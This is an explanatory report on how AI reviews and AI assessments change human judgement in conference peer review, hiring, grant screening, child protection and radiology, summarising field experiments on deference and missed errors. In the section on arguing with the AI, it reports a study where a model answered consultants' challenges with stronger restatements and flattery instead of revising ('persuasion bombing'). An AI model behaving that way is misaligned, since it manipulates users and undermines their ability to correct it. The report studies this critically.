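Most of the apparent favouritism disappears in comparisons between reviews of the same paper. The remaining extra 0.10 is not quite statistically significant, and neither is the 0.13 among accepted papers.

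To find out why, Sharma and colleagues randomly picked one human review of each paper as a rough guide to its quality and left that review out of the comparison. When that review gave a score of 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. For better papers, the gap nearly disappeared. AI-assisted papers were nearly three times as common in the lowest group as in the highest, so they benefited more often from the leniency AI-assisted reviewers showed to weak papers in general. One analysis still suggests that these reviewers were somewhat more lenient towards middling papers if they were AI-assisted, but the comparison within papers does not confirm this.

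This pattern is a more worrying sign of weakened critique than a uniform rise in scores. Weak papers have the most serious faults, so a reviewer who overlooks serious faults will overrate these papers most. However, reviewers who use AI may simply avoid extreme scores. In the ICLR data, scores from AI-assisted reviews fell in the middle of the scale more often. A reviewer who lists every fault in a bad paper but gives it a five instead of a three has still criticised it thoroughly.

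Sharma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to review papers on its own. It gave almost every paper a six or a seven, whatever the paper's quality. For human-written papers at ICLR 2025, it scored an average of 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, while people using AI scored an average of 0.24 points higher. So most people who used AI can't have just copied a score like GPT-4o's.

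But a few of them might have copied such a score. If 15% of AI-assisted reviewers had done so and the rest had used AI only to correct their grammar, the average gap would still be 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24 points. The gap would be the same if AI had raised every AI-assisted reviewer's score by 0.24 points. A conference would need different remedies for a few reviewers who have stopped reviewing than for a whole group who still read the papers but are slightly anchored, and the average score can't distinguish between the two. Newer models may also give quite different scores, so the size of the gap is specific to the models that reviewers used in those years.

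### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should avoid some of these problems. NeurIPS built a language model into its reviewing website. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns participating reviewers to one of three conditions: no AI help, access to the model with minimal guidance, or access with more structured guidance on how to use it. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition they came from.

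The conference records everything that reviewers ask the model and everything it returns, so researchers don't have to guess from the finished text whether someone used the official tool, or rely on reviewers to remember what they used it for. Assigning the condition separately for each paper also lets researchers compare the same person's reviews with and without AI, which would separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose it.

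As of early December 2026, no results seem to have appeared. Any results will come from reviewers who volunteered and papers whose authors agreed to take part. Reviewers in the unassisted condition can still open ChatGPT in another window, which would shrink the measured effect, as rule-breaking did at ICML. No seeded faults appear in the published design, and area chairs may again prefer longer reviews, so it could be hard to tell whether AI help makes reviews more thorough or just longer.

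The records could still show what reviewers add to the model's criticism, which none of the other studies of peer review could. When a reviewer has asked the model for a paper's weaknesses, researchers can compare its answer with the finished review and count the objections the reviewer added. They could then check how serious those objections were, and whether reviewers in the unassisted condition raised more such objections about the same paper.

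## What happens when an AI review sits beside the human ones?

AAAI-26, an AI conference that ran its reviewing from August to November 2025, added a complete AI review to the human ones for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 through separate stages that checked a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, then had the model criticise and revise its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Each review carried a label saying an AI had written it. It listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace any human reviewer.

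The conference reviewed papers in two phases. In the first, each paper received at least two human reviews and an AI review. Senior committee members and area chairs could read these together when deciding which papers to promote to the second phase, where more human reviewers joined. Authors and ordinary reviewers seem to have seen the AI review later, either when the conference announced the first rejections or, for promoted papers, when authors began writing their replies. Everyone could then use it in the discussion before the final decision.

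Most reviewers had therefore probably finished their own reviews before they saw the AI's, as at ICLR 2025. The AI review was a true first pass mainly for the chairs, who had it before they made any judgement.

### What did people think of it?

The organisers' survey drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three, overemphasising minor issues, making more technical errors of their own and giving slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

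The reviewers and chairs also answered questions about how the AI review compared with what a person would have written:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooked points a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

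The 13.8% measures changes of opinion, not how much criticism people contributed, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A reviewer might notice during the discussion that the authors avoided one of her questions, but let it go because the AI has already raised nine other issues. She could still truthfully say that the AI review had no effect on her opinion of the paper. A reviewer who reports an effect may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as learning about a real error in a proof.

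If every reviewer had a 13.8% chance of changing their evaluation because of the AI review, independently of the others, the AI would have changed at least one evaluation on 36% of papers with three reviewers.

AAAI-26 gave every paper an AI review, so the organisers had no papers without one to compare against and could not tell whether reviewers did less. The previous year's conference can't serve as the comparison, because submissions had since doubled and the committee had nearly tripled, so many of the reviewers were different people. The respondents also chose to take part, and only 12 area chairs answered about an AI review. At ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues did compare randomly assigned groups, but not for full AI reviews.

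To measure how many faults the AI finds, the organisers had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The AAAI-26 system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the test can't show how many of the remaining errors a person would have caught, with or without the AI's review.

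### Do AI reviews repeat one another?

A review panel is less useful when its members all notice the same things, even if each works as hard as before. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by converting each one into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and wording. Two reviews with identical lists would have a similarity score of 1.

| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
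| Same paper (60 ICLR 2026 papers) | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, reviews by GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, reviews by a Claude model | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Different papers, real ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

The first three rows use AI reviews that the researchers generated themselves. The last row covers all 75,800 reviews at the conference and compares those that a detector classed as fully AI-generated with the rest. The gap there is much smaller, perhaps because reviewers used different models and prompts, and because some of the "human" reviews had AI help.

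Reviews can share wording without making the same criticism. The Claude model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, but the full question could have been different each time. But the similarity within papers increased when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock introductions don't fully explain it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared individual criticisms, which is a better test. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, they collected the human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same papers. They paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, and another model, checked against hand-labelled examples, judged whether both made the same point about the same thing. They did in 3.4% of pairs from two humans,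 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two AIs.

AI reviewers repeat one another, but a single AI review reduces the variety of a human panel's criticisms very little. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human's criticisms, and a second human raised about 26%. The AAAI-26 arrangement, with one AI review beside several human reviews written separately, fits this finding well. Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would be different. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things a human had criticised, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time.

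### Several reviewers, one critique

Variety is at much greater risk when all the human reviewers start from the same AI review. With *n* referees who search independently, the detection formula becomes

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ,

where *a* is still the share of faults the AI finds and *r* is the share of the rest that each referee finds.

Suppose three referees would each find 40% of a paper's faults alone. Without an AI, they find 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, between them. Now suppose they all read a review by an AI that finds 60%, more than any one of them. If they search as well as before, the total rises to 91%. If each finds only 10% of what the AI missed, the total falls to 71%, which is lower than without the AI.

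Adding an AI review can't reduce the number of faults found when there is only one referee, because the AI alone finds more than that referee does. It can when there are three, because together they find more than the AI. In this example, each of the three has to find at least 19% of the faults the AI missed for the panel to do as well as it would have without the AI.

Real faults vary in difficulty, so three referees will usually find fewer than this calculation suggests. Referees who share an AI review will usually find fewer too. If the review points all three to the statistics, they will probably find the same few extra faults.

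Scores have a similar problem. Averaging four scores helps because one referee's harshness can cancel out another's leniency, but it can't remove an error they all share. If the errors of *n* referees have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent referees. With a correlation of 0.5, four referees are worth 1.6. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.15 with human scores. These figures can't go straight into the formula, since referees may also agree because they have both judged the paper correctly. The weak agreement with humans suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, although human scores are noisy too.

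A small trial illustrates how a shared critique might affect scores. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, chose a paper that ICLR 2025 had rejected after its four reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. They had ChatGPT write a long critique without a score and gave it to four new people, who could open the paper if they wished. The new scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from five points to one. A chair who sees a 3 and an 8 knows that somebody needs to look at the paper again, but would get no such warning from four scores around 5.

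All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and two never opened the paper. One of those two wrote that the AI review "does not identify any novel key technologies" and concluded that the paper was strictly an experimental study. This reviewer took the lack of any mention in the AI review as evidence that the paper had no such technologies, and in this way a human review can repeat an AI's omission.

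Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the scores near the borderline. That is plausible, but a trial with one paper and four people is too small to prove it. The original reviewers were different people, and their scores date from after the authors replied. The trial also had no group that reviewed the paper without the AI critique.

### Do chairs who write with AI decide differently?

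Area chairs face a similar temptation when they summarise the reviews, because language models summarise well. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in about 49% of chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025. They also compared papers across the 2024 and 2025 conferences that had the same average score, spread of scores and research area. Papers were more likely to be accepted when the chair's summary showed signs of AI use.

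The effect is modest. The coefficient of 0.214 in their model corresponds to a rise of about 24% in the odds of acceptance, which would move a paper from a 50% chance to a 55% chance. Raising the paper's average score by 0.06 points would have had the same effect.

AI help may make chairs less inclined to object. A chair who wants to reject a paper that its reviewers quite liked has to build a case, while an AI summary of their mild remarks may read like a case for acceptance. But chairs may also decide first and then choose whether to write with AI. If they use it for routine acceptances and write difficult rejections by hand, the reviews written with AI would recommend acceptance more often even if AI hadn't influenced any decision.

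The chairs don't seem to have copied an AI's verdict. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it which to accept, it accepted 19.1%, while the real chairs had accepted 46.5%. A different model or prompt might have accepted more, but GPT-4o's low acceptance rate can't explain why chairs with AI help were more lenient.

### What if the AI's review is better?

Weaker human critique matters less if the AI's critique is already better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case that it is. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on colleagues' drafts. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with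 only the guidelines the humans had received and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, ranked the AI's review above the human's in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of reviewing that King and Worthington examined. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and incorrect claims were about a third as common as in the human reviews. In case GPT-5.5 simply favored AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample blind. The editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

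This result is not easily explained by tired or careless referees. But the service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, takes the result as a demonstration limited to improving papers, and thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. King and Worthington also compared one review with another, and a review that wins nearly every such comparison can still be a poor one for a whole panel to share. They say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

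The results of the study of *Nature*-family papers are more mixed. Without an AI judge, 45 scientists from the papers' own fields spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. The table compares GPT-5.2, the best of the three AI reviewers, with the human reviewers the scientists rated best and worst on each paper.

| | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
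| Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% |
| Total number of such criticisms | 544 | 244 | 259 |

A typical criticism from GPT-5.2 was more useful than one from the best human, but also more likely to be wrong. King and Worthington found that AI criticisms were less likely to be wrong than human ones, possibly because they used a newer model and papers from other fields. The last row shows that the best human produced about twice as many good criticisms as the AI, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues limited the AI to five criticisms per paper and let the humans write as many as they liked. That limit makes it unfair to call the AI less thorough, but a team that replaced the best human's review with this AI review would still have lost a lot of useful criticism.

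### What would be lost if people objected less?

Of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, a single AI reviewer raised about 36%, and the three AI reviewers together raised 59%. If the humans had raised no criticisms, the authors would have missed about two-fifths of these even with all three AI reviews. But 26% of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

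Later models didn't clearly close the gap. On a benchmark built from the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 39% of the good human criticisms. GPT-5.4 recovered 27%, or 42% when it was allowed 15 criticisms per paper. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these tests and may well do better.

The harm depends on which objections people stop making. The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for statistical and methodological rigour, and for reading the code submitted with a paper. One expert was impressed that an AI had checked a paper's equations against its code, and admitted to rarely doing this because it takes too long. If a referee spends less time on checks like these because an AI has done them, the review may be little worse for it.

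The most common complaint was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that the laboratory CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. AAAI-26 respondents most often complained that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. If specialists stop asking whether a result is new or important, the AI review is less likely to replace their judgement on those questions.

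People also need to criticise the AI's review. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in its climate models. The paper had a calibration procedure for this, with its own equation. A referee who had read the methods section would know that the objection was wrong, but a chair who had read only the reviews might count it against the paper.

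## How do managers and other evaluators respond to an AI assessment?

A manager who opens a report with an AI's assessment attached is in much the same position as an area chair who opens an AI review, except that the manager usually knows the author and often nobody else will check the work. Three field experiments come fairly close to this situation. They tested recruiters judging job applications, screeners judging competition proposals, and social workers deciding which families to investigate. But they were all judging strangers, and the AI mostly gave them a verdict or a score instead of a list of faults. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether evaluators defer to an AI than of what a manager would miss in a colleague's report.

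### Do recruiters try less hard with a better AI?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

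About a quarter of the recruiters, chosen at random, worked without AI. Each of the others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or practically always, and learned its accuracy from the instructions. They first judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, and found out after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications. Figures in the table for recruiters with AI are the averages for recruiters without AI plus the effects that Dell'Acqua estimated.

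| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But those with the 85% AI were hardly any quicker than recruiters with no AI. So it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters more diligent, perhaps because they felt they had to check it, than that the better AI made them less diligent. They don't seem to have spent the extra time finding more information, since they had to click to open each part of an application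 and the number of clicks barely changed.

The experiment is better known for the claim that a better AI led to worse decisions, but the evidence for that is weaker. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap is borderline significant on the measure that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision. Dell'Acqua attributes the effect mostly to experienced recruiters, but the differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters are small compared with their margins of error.

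Dell'Acqua had predicted the result with a model of rational effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful reading always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. Reading carefully is then worth 0.8. If the AI's assessment of an applicant is 75% likely to be right, following it is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter reads carefully and decides correctly. If a better AI's assessment is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter follows it and is wrong 15% of the time. The recruiter is better off for saving the effort, but the employer is worse off because more decisions are wrong.

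This depends on careful reading being much more accurate than the AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect accuracy is a simplification and thinks the tension would remain without that assumption. But the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time, so it isn't clear that reading more carefully would have brought them close to 85%.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right 74% of the time, and would have matched its accuracy by always following it. He thinks employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them alert.

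The follow rate gives a rough idea of what went wrong. Out of 100 applications, the 85% AI got 15 wrong, and recruiters overruled it on about 26. For them to end up with 74 correct decisions, about 8 of those 26 must have been corrections and 18 must have been new mistakes. They caught around half of the AI's errors, which is respectable, but they rejected good advice more than twice as often as bad advice, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

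That estimate assumes that following the AI just means making the decision it recommended. The figures for the 75% AI cast some doubt on this. If the assumption were right, recruiters would have corrected 24 of that AI's 25 errors while overturning 23 of its 75 correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The 53% figure also looks too low to be plain agreement, because recruiters who ignored the AI completely would have agreed with it about 60% of the time by chance.

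Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have influenced them as much as the percentages did. They had little chance to learn from experience how the AIs differed, because in eight practice applications the better AI would make an average of 1.2 mistakes and the weaker one would make 2.

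The experiment suggests that a manager can weaken a review by making bad objections as well as by missing good ones. If the AI is better than the manager at a narrow task, such as checking whether a forecast follows from its data, more objections from the manager may make the review worse. Most reports raise broader questions that have no answer key.

### What happens when the AI gives reasons?

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied a judgement that is closer to a manager's. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, had to decide which of 48 proposals on health equity were good enough for the next round. The 228 screeners, 72 of whom were experts, applied both factual and subjective criteria. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same recommendation with written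 reasons.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. Seeing GPT-4's written reasons made no difference to whether screeners followed its recommendation to pass a proposal or to fail one on factual grounds. When it recommended failing a proposal on a matter of opinion, screeners who could see its reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who could not. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

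If a rejection counts as a challenge, the AI led people to challenge the proposals more. Peer reviewers who used AI tended to err the other way, giving weak papers higher scores. A first-pass AI may therefore pull people towards whatever it tends to recommend, which doesn't necessarily make them more lenient. An organisation could see more objections from its managers but get less of their own judgement.

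The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of a panel of four experts. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. The reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI but not more accurate. A newer version of the paper concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). Both versions found that the reasons added nothing useful, but they differ on whether the reasons cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

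Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* gives some figures from the newer version. Without AI, 54% of screeners' decisions matched what the AI would have recommended. When screeners saw the AI's verdict, about 75% matched, whether or not the verdict came with written reasons, so seeing the verdict alone must have changed around a fifth of the decisions. The reasons did harm, though, because screeners who saw them rejected substantially more proposals that the panel wanted to keep.

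Lane and colleagues use the term "productive override" for cases where someone spots that the AI is wrong and decides otherwise. This is very close to what the residual detection rate measures. According to Wright, the researchers found that written reasons suppressed these overrides. The panel's opinion is only a rough standard, though, because four experts can be wrong about which health projects will work. They may be wrong most often about unusual proposals, and the researchers worry that written reasons lead people to reject those same proposals.

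Screeners whose mouse clicks showed them looking more closely at a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with reasons. This is encouraging if they checked the facts and found the AI mistaken, but they may instead have disagreed from the start and looked for support. Either way, reasons are probably more useful when someone can check them. If an AI tells a manager that a budget counts the same salary twice, she can check the budget. If it tells her that a plan lacks focus, she has nothing specific to check and may adopt the criticism because it sounds sensible.

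*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment, also found that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change how accurate people were, however persuasive the explanations were.

An AI's explanations can also prompt people to overrule it. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and others in which some explanations highlighted a person's gender and others highlighted facts relevant to the task. People overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others, so an organisation that counted overrides as a sign of healthy scepticism would have been misled.

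People may also prefer not to know the reasons for an AI's assessment. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) put participants in the role of a lender who uses an AI to predict which borrowers will default. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even where its advice would have made the most money. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A manager with a target to meet might likewise accept an AI's approval of a convenient report without looking at the AI's reasons. That would be a different problem from complacency, and making the reasons available wouldn't solve it, because the manager could choose not to read them.

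### Can an evaluator argue with the AI?

A field study by Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues suggests that an AI may not correct itself when a manager questions an assessment that looks wrong. More than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with a language model and checked its answers. According to a summary by State of AI, when a consultant checked the model's facts, disagreed with it or pointed out an inconsistency, the model restated its conclusion more forcefully instead of revising it, and added flattery, comparisons and dashboards that nobody had asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

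Challenging an AI is quite different from challenging a colleague. If a director asks a junior analyst "are you sure about the growth rate?", the analyst will probably check. A model can produce three more paragraphs supporting the rate within seconds, which gives the director more to read and refute. If she is short of time, she may drop the objection without being persuaded it was wrong.

An AI reviewer should defend its answer when the answer is right. One that conceded every objection would be useless, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have benefited from one that defended its answers. But a fluent defence looks much the same whether or not the answer is correct. The consultants were using the model as a partner in their work, so the finding is about persuasion in conversation and may not apply to a manager who receives a finished AI assessment and never replies to it.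 Newer models may also respond differently.

A manager who doubts an AI's claim would probably do better to check the spreadsheet than to ask the AI to justify the claim. In the competition experiment, screeners overrode the AI more often when they paid closer attention to factual reasons, and they could check those facts in the proposal.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

Social workers in a Colorado county used an algorithm's assessment without simply following it, and children seem to have been safer as a result. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people, led by a supervisor, review reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, randomly varied whether the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely each child in a family was to enter foster care within two years. The score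 was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not reflect the new allegation.

The experiment covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, although this result alone falls just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not this way of combining them, and other ways gave similar results.

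Having the algorithm's score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. When the team had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whose cases the team closed without an investigation also had fewer worrying hospital visits later. The teams did not investigate more families, and their discussions didn't get noticeably longer or shorter. If they had merely deferred to the algorithm, they would have investigated children with high scores more often than before. They did not, so they must have been making better use of something other than the score.

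The algorithm had no data on the new allegation, which somebody had just read out. Grimon and Mills analysed teams' notes to see whether discussion had moved towards information like this. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills interpret this as teams shifting their attention to family structure and recent changes, which complement what the algorithm measures.

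The notes are weaker evidence than the hospital records. The screen listed a separate score for every child, so note-takers might mention siblings just because they were writing down the scores. The list of words about time includes "past", "previous" and abbreviations for "history", which could refer to family history, and the algorithm already had data on that. The overall change was also slight. Given one discussion where the team had seen the score and one where it hadn't, a program using the topics in the notes would correctly identify which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

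Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that any machine assessment makes people stop thinking. The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, including those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". Looking up a family's history takes effort, so a team that gets it summarized in one number may have more attention left for the allegation. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that the number itself mattered little and that seeing it just reminded people to consider the family's past.

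The experiment differs from the other two in ways that may explain the better outcome. The teams heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score. Their training had included examples of why the score should not decide a case on its own, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no history, which the law requires them to investigate. They also knew what went into the score, and therefore what it left out. Supervisors who spoke to Grimon and Mills at the end of the trial still remembered that the score only summarised history.

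*Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research on decisions in which a person and an AI see the same evidence. People can mistake the AI's repetition of that evidence for an independent second opinion, and a stronger AI can then make the joint decision worse. Suppose a manager has no view about a project until she reads a sales forecast that makes her 75% sure it will succeed, which is odds of three to one. An AI reads the same forecast and also recommends the project. If she counts its recommendation as new evidence of the same strength, her odds rise to nine to one, or 90%, even though both judgments rest on the same forecast.

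A review tool that reads a report and comments on it is in this position, because the manager has the same report. The social workers' score is more like a tool that shows the manager how accurate the department's last ten forecasts were and leaves her to read the new one. Such a tool is less like the usual AI first-pass review, so the experiment doesn't show that AI comments on the report itself would be equally harmless.

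### What might hierarchy change?

The recruiters and the competition screeners each made their own decisions. In an organisation, a report often passes through several people of different ranks, and each may know that an AI has already approved it.

Suppose an AI has assessed a department's forecast as sound, and the head of department mentions this at the start of a meeting. A junior analyst thinks one of the assumptions is out of date. To say so, she has to disagree with both the author and the AI, in front of a boss who has just cited the AI with approval. If she is wrong, the mistake will look worse because the AI had already given everyone the answer. It would be understandable if she kept quiet, and the review would then lose her objection even if she had read the forecast carefully and trusted the AI no more than before.

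An AI assessment could also make criticism easier to voice. In the *Level Up!* survey, some programmers found criticism easier to give because they could attribute it to the AI. A junior analyst whose doubt also appears in the AI's assessment can raise it without seeming to attack anyone. If both effects are real, juniors would raise more of the objections in the AI's assessment and fewer of those it omits.

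The child-protection teams are the nearest thing to a test. The supervisor usually looked up the score for the group, and the team had to discuss each case until everyone agreed. The decisions improved, even though people in that arrangement could have felt unable to disagree with the score. But Grimon and Mills studied a shared set of notes, which don't show who said what, so juniors may have objected more, less or just as often. The score also wasn't a judgement on anybody's work, and a social worker could disagree with it without contradicting a colleague.

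Managers also decide what to reward staff for. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, finds that motivating people to oversee an AI can cost an organisation more as the AI becomes more reliable. One possible reason is that, if staff are rewarded only for the errors they catch, each reward has to be larger when errors are rarer. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and always catches an error. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, finding an error takes ten checks on average, so the reward has to be worth at least 100 minutes of work. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the reward has to be worth at least 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. Paying staff for the time they spend checking avoids such large rewards, but the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot still missed defects despite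 putting in the time.

Auditing would be a good place to study this, because juniors prepare files and seniors formally review them. A firm could seed the same errors in several files and attach an AI's approval to a random half of them. It could ask the juniors to write down their concerns privately before the team met, and count how many of those concerns they raised with the senior. If the private lists were equally long in both groups but juniors with the AI's approval raised fewer concerns, the approval would be discouraging them from speaking up. If their private lists were shorter too, they would also be finding fewer problems.

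## Do doctors miss more when AI has read the scan first?

In medicine, it often becomes clear later whether a reviewer was right. If a radiologist clears a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer a year later, researchers can count the scan as a possible miss. This lets them measure how much disease doctors miss, as well as how often doctors agree with an AI.

How often radiologists agree with an AI is hard to interpret on its own. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed over 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a hospital system introduced an AI. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. They may have relaxed because the AI had found nothing, but most of these scans are clear, so two careful readers working separately would also usually agree. When the AI did report a clot,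 radiologists rejected 30% of its findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a modest rise in missed clots.

### Following a wrong rating

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

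| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. They were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that were too high. But even the very experienced radiologists were right only a little over half as often when the AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was correct.

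The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone on the 12 that came with wrong suggestions. Some of those mammograms may simply have been harder to rate. A wrong rating can also be a false alarm rather than a missed cancer.

No patient's care depended on the answers, and the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases (30%). Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that real systems err far less often. The high error rate exaggerates how often this kind of harm would occur. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall, but if they had behaved the same way with only one wrong suggestion, they would have been right about 78% of the time. However, people might follow a wrong suggestion even more readily when the AI rarely makes one.

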